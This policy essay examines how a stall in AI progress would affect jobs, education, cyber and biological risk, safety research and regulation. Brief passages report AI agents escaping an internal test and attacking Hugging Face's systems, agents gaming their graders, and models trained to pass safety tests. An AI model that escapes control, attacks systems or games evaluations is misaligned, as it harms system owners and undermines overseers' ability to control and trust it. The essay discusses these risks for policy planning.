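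These figures leave out people who were never hired. A report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimates the shortfall in white-collar jobs by extending the employment trend from 2005 to 2019. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million such jobs, but it has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

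The gap of 1.5 million is a poor measure of AI's effect because it includes everything that has moved white-collar employment away from its earlier trend. The report cites higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom among these factors. The decline also began only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised around it.

Comparing occupations with one another removes some of these influences. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. After November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89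 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms reduced employment mostly by hiring fewer young people, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

The pattern holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work, but two other checks weaken it. Adjusting for education cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 per cent. It is unclear whether that adjustment removes a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the national American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured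 what AI caused.

Germany shows a similar split. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Munich, presents an indicator covering 140 occupations. In those most exposed to AI, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 fell by 14 per cent from mid-2022 to early 2026, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment rose by 1.8 per cent. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, finds the pattern very hard to explain by anything except AI, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Dow Jones Newswires' *Ifo* reports that the researchers are more cautious and want to examine other possible explanations: demographic change, longer education and the difficulty of training newcomers who work from home.

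Other European evidence suggests the opposite. The EU agency Eurofound sorted occupations by how much their workers actually use AI, in all 27 member states from 2011 to 2025. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports its figures. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent for young people and from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop. The share of newly hired young people entering occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 per cent in 2019 to 30.3 per cent in 2025. An economy-wide slump in hiring would produce these figures even if AI had no effect.

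Norway has some of the best data, because researchers there can follow every employer and employee. AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* describes an analysis of the full records from 2015 to March 2025, which found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers. The data end before the strongest agents arrived, but that can't fully explain the difference from America, where the gap had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025. Norwegian firms may use AI differently, or something besides AI may be holding back young Americans.

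Surveys of firms come closer to showing whether AI caused changes in employment, but they rely on what managers report. Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026) summarises a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which 4 per cent of service firms using AI had laid people off because of it, 34 per cent were retraining staff, and about 15 per cent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study in which heavy users of AI were about 4 per cent more likely to hire. Firms that invested in AI were nearly 2 per cent more likely to recruit than those that did not, but investment made little difference to employment in large firms. The link between AI and hiring may arise because growing firms have more money to spend on AI. The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers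 on a massive scale yet, says ECB* reports that firms using AI mainly to cut labour costs hire less and lay off more.

What employers report about hiring can also conflict with payroll data. In a spring 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers, 46 per cent of those whose firms had at least explored AI said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they had cut it, according to Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The survey and the payroll data could both be right, because the survey counts firms rather than jobs. If ten small companies each hire one more trainee and a bank hires five hundred fewer, most of the firms have increased hiring, but there are 490 fewer trainees overall.

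AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for work it can automate, at least in the United States, but nobody knows by how much. A stall would not stop this soon. In the New York survey, the median service firm using AI reported that only 17 per cent of its employees used it, so use could still spread much further. Elmendorf thinks we can infer very little about AI's effects on jobs in five to fifteen years from its effects so far.

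### Choosing a career

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later the United States is short of radiologists, and patients wait longer for their scans. A medical student who took his advice gave up one of the best-paid specialities.

Young people now face the same choice in many more occupations. newmoney's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα* describes growing interest in trades such as construction and plumbing. It cites a Pew survey in which 73 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points from two years earlier. Recent graduates have reasons to hesitate about office work, since 5.6 per cent of them were unemployed in the second quarter of 2026 and 42 per cent had jobs that did not require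 a degree.

Whether a student gains financially by avoiding an occupation exposed to AI depends largely on when automation arrives. Suppose the occupation pays $10,000 a year more than a safer one, and that anyone who loses it to AI then earns $15,000 a year less than if they had chosen the safer one at the start. Over the first fifteen years of a career, the two choices break even if the job lasts nine years, because the $90,000 gained in those years equals the $90,000 lost in the next six. An accountant whose job disappeared after twelve years would still be $75,000 ahead. If a stall postponed automation past the ninth year, a student who had avoided the occupation would have earned less than one who entered it.

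A stall would also change which skills are worth learning. AI's weaknesses in 2026, such as guessing when it lacks the information to answer, would last long enough for a student to build a career on catching its mistakes. If progress continued, that skill might be obsolete before the student graduated.

Employers are making a similar bet. A law firm that stops hiring trainees saves money now, and will not miss them if AI can do a partner's work by the time today's partners retire. If AI stalls at the level of a trainee, the firm will be short of experienced lawyers in the 2030s and will have to outbid its rivals for them, which would benefit the young people who did get hired. Fuest warns that Europe could end up with skill shortages and unemployment at the same time, because young people who never got a first job cannot fill the senior posts. Few firms have much reason to train people to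 prevent this, since competitors can hire them away.

### Schools and universities

Research on AI in education lags behind the technology. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

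One experiment shows why such tests are useful and how quickly they become outdated. In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam where AI was not allowed. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the drop in exam results. By the time a journal published the study in 2025, GPT-4 was two years old and reasoning models had overtaken it.

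In a stall, a finding like that would stay useful. Researchers could follow pupils for five years rather than a few lessons, repeat the trial in other countries, and learn whether early use of AI later weakens pupils' writing or arithmetic. An education ministry could try different rules in different schools and adopt the better one before the technology changed. Universities would gain more, because a degree that takes two years to design and four to teach produces its first graduates six years after planning starts.

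Existing models already write passable essays, so a plateau would not bring back the old essay assignment. Companies would keep changing their products, and pupils would find new ways to use them. But teachers could learn once what AI can do, rather than having to relearn it every school year.

### Would slower change be easier?

Asked whether there was enough time to prepare workers, Raimondo told Chalfant, "I think we have a bit of time", because companies need to reorganise before AI can disrupt jobs on a large scale. A stall would extend that period by years, though the extra time would help only if people used it. Older workers could reach retirement before the disruption, and school-leavers could choose a course knowing roughly what AI would be able to do when they finished.

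The time might equally be wasted. Jobs that are never advertised attract less attention than a factory closure because they have no identifiable victim, and a loss of 1.3 per cent a year is easy to blame on interest rates. A government could therefore put off reform throughout a long plateau and be unprepared for a sudden advance. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes this danger in its "Slow Burn" scenario, where progress slows after 2028. New kinds of model might later have much larger effects, and organisations would either have had more time to prepare for them or be caught off guard.

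Slow Burn is uncomfortable for some people even before any such surprise. Employers cut or stop hiring the most junior staff in software, customer service and accountancy, and few new roles appear. People who change careers often take large pay cuts. Many of those who keep their jobs spend the day supervising AI agents whose work still needs checking. Many people oppose AI, and populist parties campaign against it.

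A long period of partial automation could also displace workers without saving much money, a problem that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute to "so-so" technologies. If an AI system answers customers' calls for 90 per cent of what a person costs, the person loses a whole wage but the company saves only a tenth of it, leaving little extra money to spend on other things and create new jobs. A much better system would displace the same worker but make everyone else noticeably richer. Falling computing costs would slowly ease this problem during a stall.

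In an OECD survey that People Matters reports, 16 per cent of workers were very or extremely worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Far fewer people, 3 per cent in the YouGov survey, say they have lost a job to AI since 2023. In 2025 Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If nothing close to that happened by the end of 2030, workers would be relieved, but they might also ignore the next warning even if it was right.

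Disappointing growth might do more lasting harm. The Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. If AI stalled, a treasury that had planned its spending around that growth would collect less tax than expected while displaced workers were asking it for help.

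## Which policies a slower path calls for

Governments have to choose policies for the 2030s before anyone knows how fast AI will improve. Better cyber defences would be useful at any speed, but a large programme of new power stations could be an expensive mistake if progress slows. Several organisations have written scenarios to help officials tell which policies depend on fast progress and which don't.

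### Slow progress in the scenario studies

In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science described five futures for 2030. In two of them, progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn", it slows because of scarce compute, the limits of current methods and a lack of data about specialised work. A fall in AI companies' share prices also holds back the economy for a while. In "Open Frontier", a conflict disrupts chip supplies, and many businesses turn to cheap open-weight models, often Chinese ones.

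The best systems can do almost the same things in both futures, but the consequences differ. On the office's scale of 1 to 5, security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier, while job displacement scores 1 and 3. Much of the difference comes from who can obtain AI and how much freedom organisations give it. Governments can influence both, even if they don't affect the pace of research.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, includes a "Plateau" scenario with an earlier and harder stop. Developers run out of good data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, firms take years to adopt AI, and investors lose patience. In one ending, "A bright winter", a giant training run produces disappointing results in 2027 and AI shares collapse, but cheap and useful tools keep spreading and most people have time to adapt. In the other, "Decentralised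 mayhem", the same run succeeds. Four months later a rival publishes a similar model for anyone to download, outsiders soon strip out its safeguards, and criminals use it against small firms and local governments.

The second ending is a poor guide to a real stall because it begins with a breakthrough. The first part of the scenario is also out of date because it has progress flattening by late 2026, but the assumptions about data and investors could still come true later.

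The Government Office for Science left UK government action out of its five scenarios so that departments can test their own policies against each one. It recommends no particular policies, but suggests giving priority to actions that help in more than one future. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* recommends three things in every scenario: more technical experts throughout government, faster ways to revise rules, and numerical forecasts that officials can use.

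*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German appliedAI Institute, puts the chance of a plateau over the next three years at 5 per cent. It lists 19 "no-regret" measures that would help however fast AI advances, including retraining, new forms of school assessment, faster public procurement and expert AI centres in government. Another 12 measures might be premature in a plateau, among them a massive expansion of Europe's computing and energy supply.

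Preparation for cyberattacks by AI agents should move from the second list to the first, because organisations need defences against such attacks even if no better model ever appears. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping from an internal test in July 2026.

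### Dangerous abilities that get cheaper

A stall would limit how dangerous the best model is, but not how many people could use one like it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the cost of a given level of ability has fallen about five- to tenfold a year on the benchmarks measured. Suppose a hacking campaign needs $100,000 of computing in 2027. If the price falls fivefold a year, the same campaign will cost $800 in 2030. Even if only better chips lower the price, by a factor of 1.4 a year, it will cost about $900 by 2041.

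Lower prices increase the number of potential attackers even if a dangerous system becomes no more capable. If one person in a million would use the system to cause serious harm, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 when 10,000 people can use it and 10 when 10 million can.

Open-weight models make the spread of AI abilities hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anyone who runs one can also remove its safeguards. During a long stall, open models would probably catch up with the best closed ones, so any dangerous ability that AI had reached could become available to almost everyone. Defenders would also lose an advantage they have today. While AI keeps improving, a bank can buy a newer model than most criminals have, but in a stall both would eventually use models of about the same strength.

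Defenders would still have some advantages. A software company can run the same model that attackers use on its own code before release and fix the flaws it finds. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, so well-maintained software should get harder to attack. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep up with attacks for reasons like these. Hospitals and town councils with old software would remain exposed, because fixes protect them only once someone installs them.

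Biological and chemical weapons are a different problem because software updates cannot protect people from them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known nerve agents. Turning a design into a weapon still requires a laboratory, materials and skill, so governments can put controls at that stage. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. Screening helps regardless of which model a customer used, but customers can avoid it if even one supplier does not screen.

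### Whether safety research would catch up

Evaluators often have only a few months to study a model before its successor is released. In a stall, they could work on similar systems for years, write longer tests and learn why particular failures happen. Governments could train inspectors and write standards that stayed relevant. This extra time is one of the best reasons to think slower progress would be safer.

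The extra time would be of little use to safety researchers without funding. In both of the Government Office for Science's slow-progress scenarios, falling investment holds back safety research. AI companies pay for much of this research, so a fall in investment that ended their largest training runs would probably shrink their safety teams too. Public funding that did not depend on the companies' revenue would reduce this risk.

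Part of a decade's safety research could also become obsolete if the next advance came from a system very different from a language model. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, points out that new kinds of AI can bring new kinds of risk, and that safety methods may not carry over. Even without such an advance, present systems would keep changing as firms gave agents access to bank accounts, machinery and other agents. Each new connection could produce failures that earlier tests had missed.

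If new models were hardly stronger than old ones, requiring developers to wait before using them would do little for safety. Rules on releasing model weights, securing agents and reporting accidents would matter more, because they apply to systems already in use.

### Workers, competition and electricity

In the slower scenarios for Britain, many displaced workers find new jobs but take large pay cuts. Wage insurance fits this problem better than emergency payments for mass unemployment. If someone moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $7,500 a year for a limited period. The scheme should be open to people in any occupation, since a slow decline may affect a few workers in many places.

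Large emergency programmes are better suited to fast progress than to a slowdown. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. White-collar employment falls by more than 20 per cent there, compared with about 4 per cent in the middle scenario. Income shifts from workers to investors in every scenario, so the case for taxing capital more heavily would remain even if AI stalled, but treasuries would have time to measure the shift before rewriting the tax system.

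Companies that make models would probably compete more, because those behind could catch up. Buyers would pay less, as they do in Slow Burn. But a company with an ordinary model can still dominate a market if customers find it hard to leave. In the CFG scenario, large developers respond to the plateau by selling office software designed to lock users in. Competition authorities would then need to look less at who has the best model and more at bundled products, default settings and whether customers can move their data. They would also need to watch mergers, since a crash would let the richest companies buy struggling rivals cheaply.

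Electricity planners face a harder choice because power lines and plants take years to build, so they cannot wait to see how AI develops. Suppose a utility builds lines and power plants for one data centre, at a cost of $200 million a year. If the data centre uses and pays for only half of that capacity, the utility's other customers have to cover the remaining $100 million a year, which is $100 each if there are a million of them.

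A minimum payment can shift most of this risk to the developer. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule that makes large new data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years. In the example, a similar rule would cut the cost to other customers from $100 to $30. The rule fails if the developer goes bankrupt, so regulators also need deposits or other guarantees.

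Planners can also start with projects that would be useful without data centres. A new power line near a city could serve factories, electric cars and heat pumps, but a gas plant beside a remote data centre might have no other customer. A stall in AI's abilities might not reduce electricity demand at all, since people could still make more use of existing models. Demand would fall well short of plans mainly if investors withdrew or customers found too few uses for AI.

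### Export controls and compute thresholds

American export controls limit the advanced AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. Their value in a slowdown would depend on what caused it. If compute were the main constraint, a country with more chips could still build better models, and the controls would matter as much as before. If the methods were exhausted, extra chips would add little to the best model, and China would probably match it within a few years, though the controls could still limit how many AI agents China could run.

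A long slowdown also gives Chinese chipmakers more time to replace foreign products. The Government Office for Science thinks slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States, because competition would depend on price, manufacturing and energy. But a government that dropped export controls during a plateau might regret it if a new method suddenly made large amounts of compute valuable again. Reviewing the controls regularly would be safer than promising to keep them permanently or to end them when progress slows.

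Compute thresholds in law would also need revision, because laws written for a few exceptional models would come to cover dozens of ordinary ones. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that 235 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if past trends continue, and 61 if investment levels off once the data centres then under construction are finished.

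Raising the threshold along with the largest training runs would keep the number of covered models small. In the low-investment case, only about three models a year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer because larger models exist. Better methods would also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach in 2026 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, below the EU's threshold. Compute is still a convenient way to decide which models to examine first. In a slowdown, regulators would have more time to develop tests of dangerous abilities and base legal duties on the results instead of on compute.

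### What preparation costs if progress stalls

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that an institution which prepares for rapid progress and then meets a plateau "has lost nothing". They are writing about research institutions, which already need better ways to check AI-generated results. The agents in their experiment produced more in a few weeks than the researchers could review in months, so new procedures would be useful even with today's models. The argument does not apply to a power station built for data centres that never open.

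The table uses invented figures to show the total cost to a country in each case, in billions of dollars. Preparation costs $20 billion and reduces the harm from AI by $60 billion if progress continues, but by only $10 billion if it stalls.

| | Progress continues | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 20 + 40 in remaining harm = 60 | 20 + 20 in remaining harm = 40 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 30 |

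Preparing saves 40 if progress continues and wastes 10 if it stalls. If *p* is the probability that progress continues, preparation pays on average when:

p × 40 > (1 − p) × 10

This is true when *p* is above 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20 per cent. In general:

minimum probability = loss in a stall ÷ (loss in a stall + gain if progress continues)

In a stall, preparing for more capable AI avoids a net loss only if it prevents at least as much harm from existing systems as it costs. Retraining and cyber defence may meet that standard, but many other measures will not.

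Reversible measures lower the minimum chance of continued progress at which preparation is worthwhile. Suppose the government can stop partway once a stall is clear and save 8 of the 20 without losing the benefits in a stall. The loss in a stall then falls from 10 to 2, and the minimum falls to about 5 per cent. Flexible measures usually cost more. Renting a building for a few years, for example, costs more per year than owning it. If the flexible version cost 5 more when progress continued, the minimum would still be about 5 per cent. Governments can also build in stages, or write laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

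Rules that protect large companies have the opposite effect. A $5 million safety audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but takes half the revenue of one with $10 million. If a premature rule kept out competitors and added 30 to the loss in a stall, preparation would be worthwhile only above a 50 per cent chance of continued progress. CFG worries that the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend, could lock institutions into a plan that does not fit how AI develops.

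Failed predictions also do harm. If officials justify a programme by saying that AI will transform the economy by 2030, and it does not, voters may ignore the next warning. Adding 10 to the loss in a stall to account for this harm raises the minimum in the original example to 33 per cent. Leicht advises policymakers to say openly that a plateau is possible and to adjust their proposals accordingly. If officials have defended a programme as insurance, it does not look foolish just because the disaster did not happen.

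The appliedAI Institute gives a 95 per cent chance that progress will continue or accelerate over three years, which is above every minimum probability in these examples. This estimate is a judgement and does not cover the 2030s. It can support hiring more inspectors now, but a nuclear power station due to open in 2038 needs a justification that also holds if AI has stopped improving by then.

### Policies that start at a stated level

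Governments can avoid some of this guesswork by passing measures now that take effect only when an indicator crosses a set level. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) also calls for institutions to prepare before disruption, and according to Brookings, the company organised it around scenarios for AI's economic impact.

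An indicator used to trigger a programme has to respond in time. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* includes a modest scenario in which AI's effect is hard to see in national economic data. In that scenario, a programme tied to GDP or overall unemployment might never start, even if thousands of translators or clerks had lost their jobs.

In the United States, one federal rule extends unemployment benefits in a state when the share of covered workers claiming them is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average over the same period in the previous two years. If the share rose from 6 to 6.5 to 7 per cent over three years, this rule would not extend benefits, because the latest figure would be only 112 per cent of the earlier average. The rule works for sudden recessions but can miss gradual job losses, which a slower path for AI would probably bring. A trigger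 based only on the level of the share would avoid this problem.

Companies may also try to influence the indicator. An employer might blame AI for layoffs to impress investors, or deny AI's role to avoid a levy. Basing support on job losses from any cause would avoid disputes over whether AI caused a particular loss. It would also address an objection to OpenAI's suggestion of extra help for "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises the suggestion and compares it with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme for Americans who lost jobs because of imports, whose narrow eligibility rules excluded many workers. Supporting everyone who loses a job costs more, and some of the money goes to people whose jobs AI did not affect.

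Safety measures can work the same way. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend deciding in advance what to do when AI reaches a particular level, and defining that level by a test that evaluators can repeat on every new model. Some developers already make such commitments about their own safeguards. But a developer that runs the test itself could delay it, choose favourable conditions, or train a model to do well on that test without improving it elsewhere. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models would make this harder.

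Using several indicators can also make a policy's trigger more reliable. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger. If any one of them can trigger the policy, the chance of a false alarm is about 27 per cent. If at least two must signal danger, it falls to about 3 per cent, and the chance of detecting a real danger is about 90 per cent. This assumes that their errors are independent, which would not be true of two AI benchmarks built from similar tasks.

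Triggers work better when progress is slow. If a safeguard takes two years to build, the warning has to come two years before the danger. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in those two years, so the government would have to act while AI was still far from the dangerous level. If it doubles every 20 months, it grows only about 2.3-fold, and a warning level just below half the dangerous one would give enough time.

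### If the stall is temporary

The two columns of the decision table leave out a third possibility, that progress stalls and then resumes. Leicht warned about this in August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. With few new advances to worry about, politicians may lose interest in regulation while companies press them to remove safeguards in the hope of restarting growth.

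The danger could grow during a stall. Chips would keep getting cheaper, so a new method could use far more compute from the start. Leicht imagines today's language models first appearing when compute was a hundred times as cost-efficient. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 years, roughly the length of a stall from 2027 to 2041. The new systems would also spread faster than ChatGPT did. Early language models made many of their mistakes when few organisations depended on them, but by 2041 a new model could replace an old one overnight in hospitals, banks and government offices.

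This makes it risky to cancel a reversible measure as soon as progress slows. In the worked example, cancelling saves 8, but if progress resumes before the government can rebuild the measure, the country suffers about 50 in harm that the measure would have prevented. Keeping the measure is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a restart is above 8 ÷ 50, or 16 per cent.

Leicht assumes a plateau would probably be temporary. If it were permanent, a government that kept every programme going would waste a lot of money. It could keep only the least expensive parts, such as a staff of experts who test new models and the legal power to inspect them. Those experts would have work to do even in a permanent stall, because dangerous abilities would still be getting cheaper. If the government dismissed them and progress resumed, it would have to recruit and train a new team while the new systems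 were already spreading.
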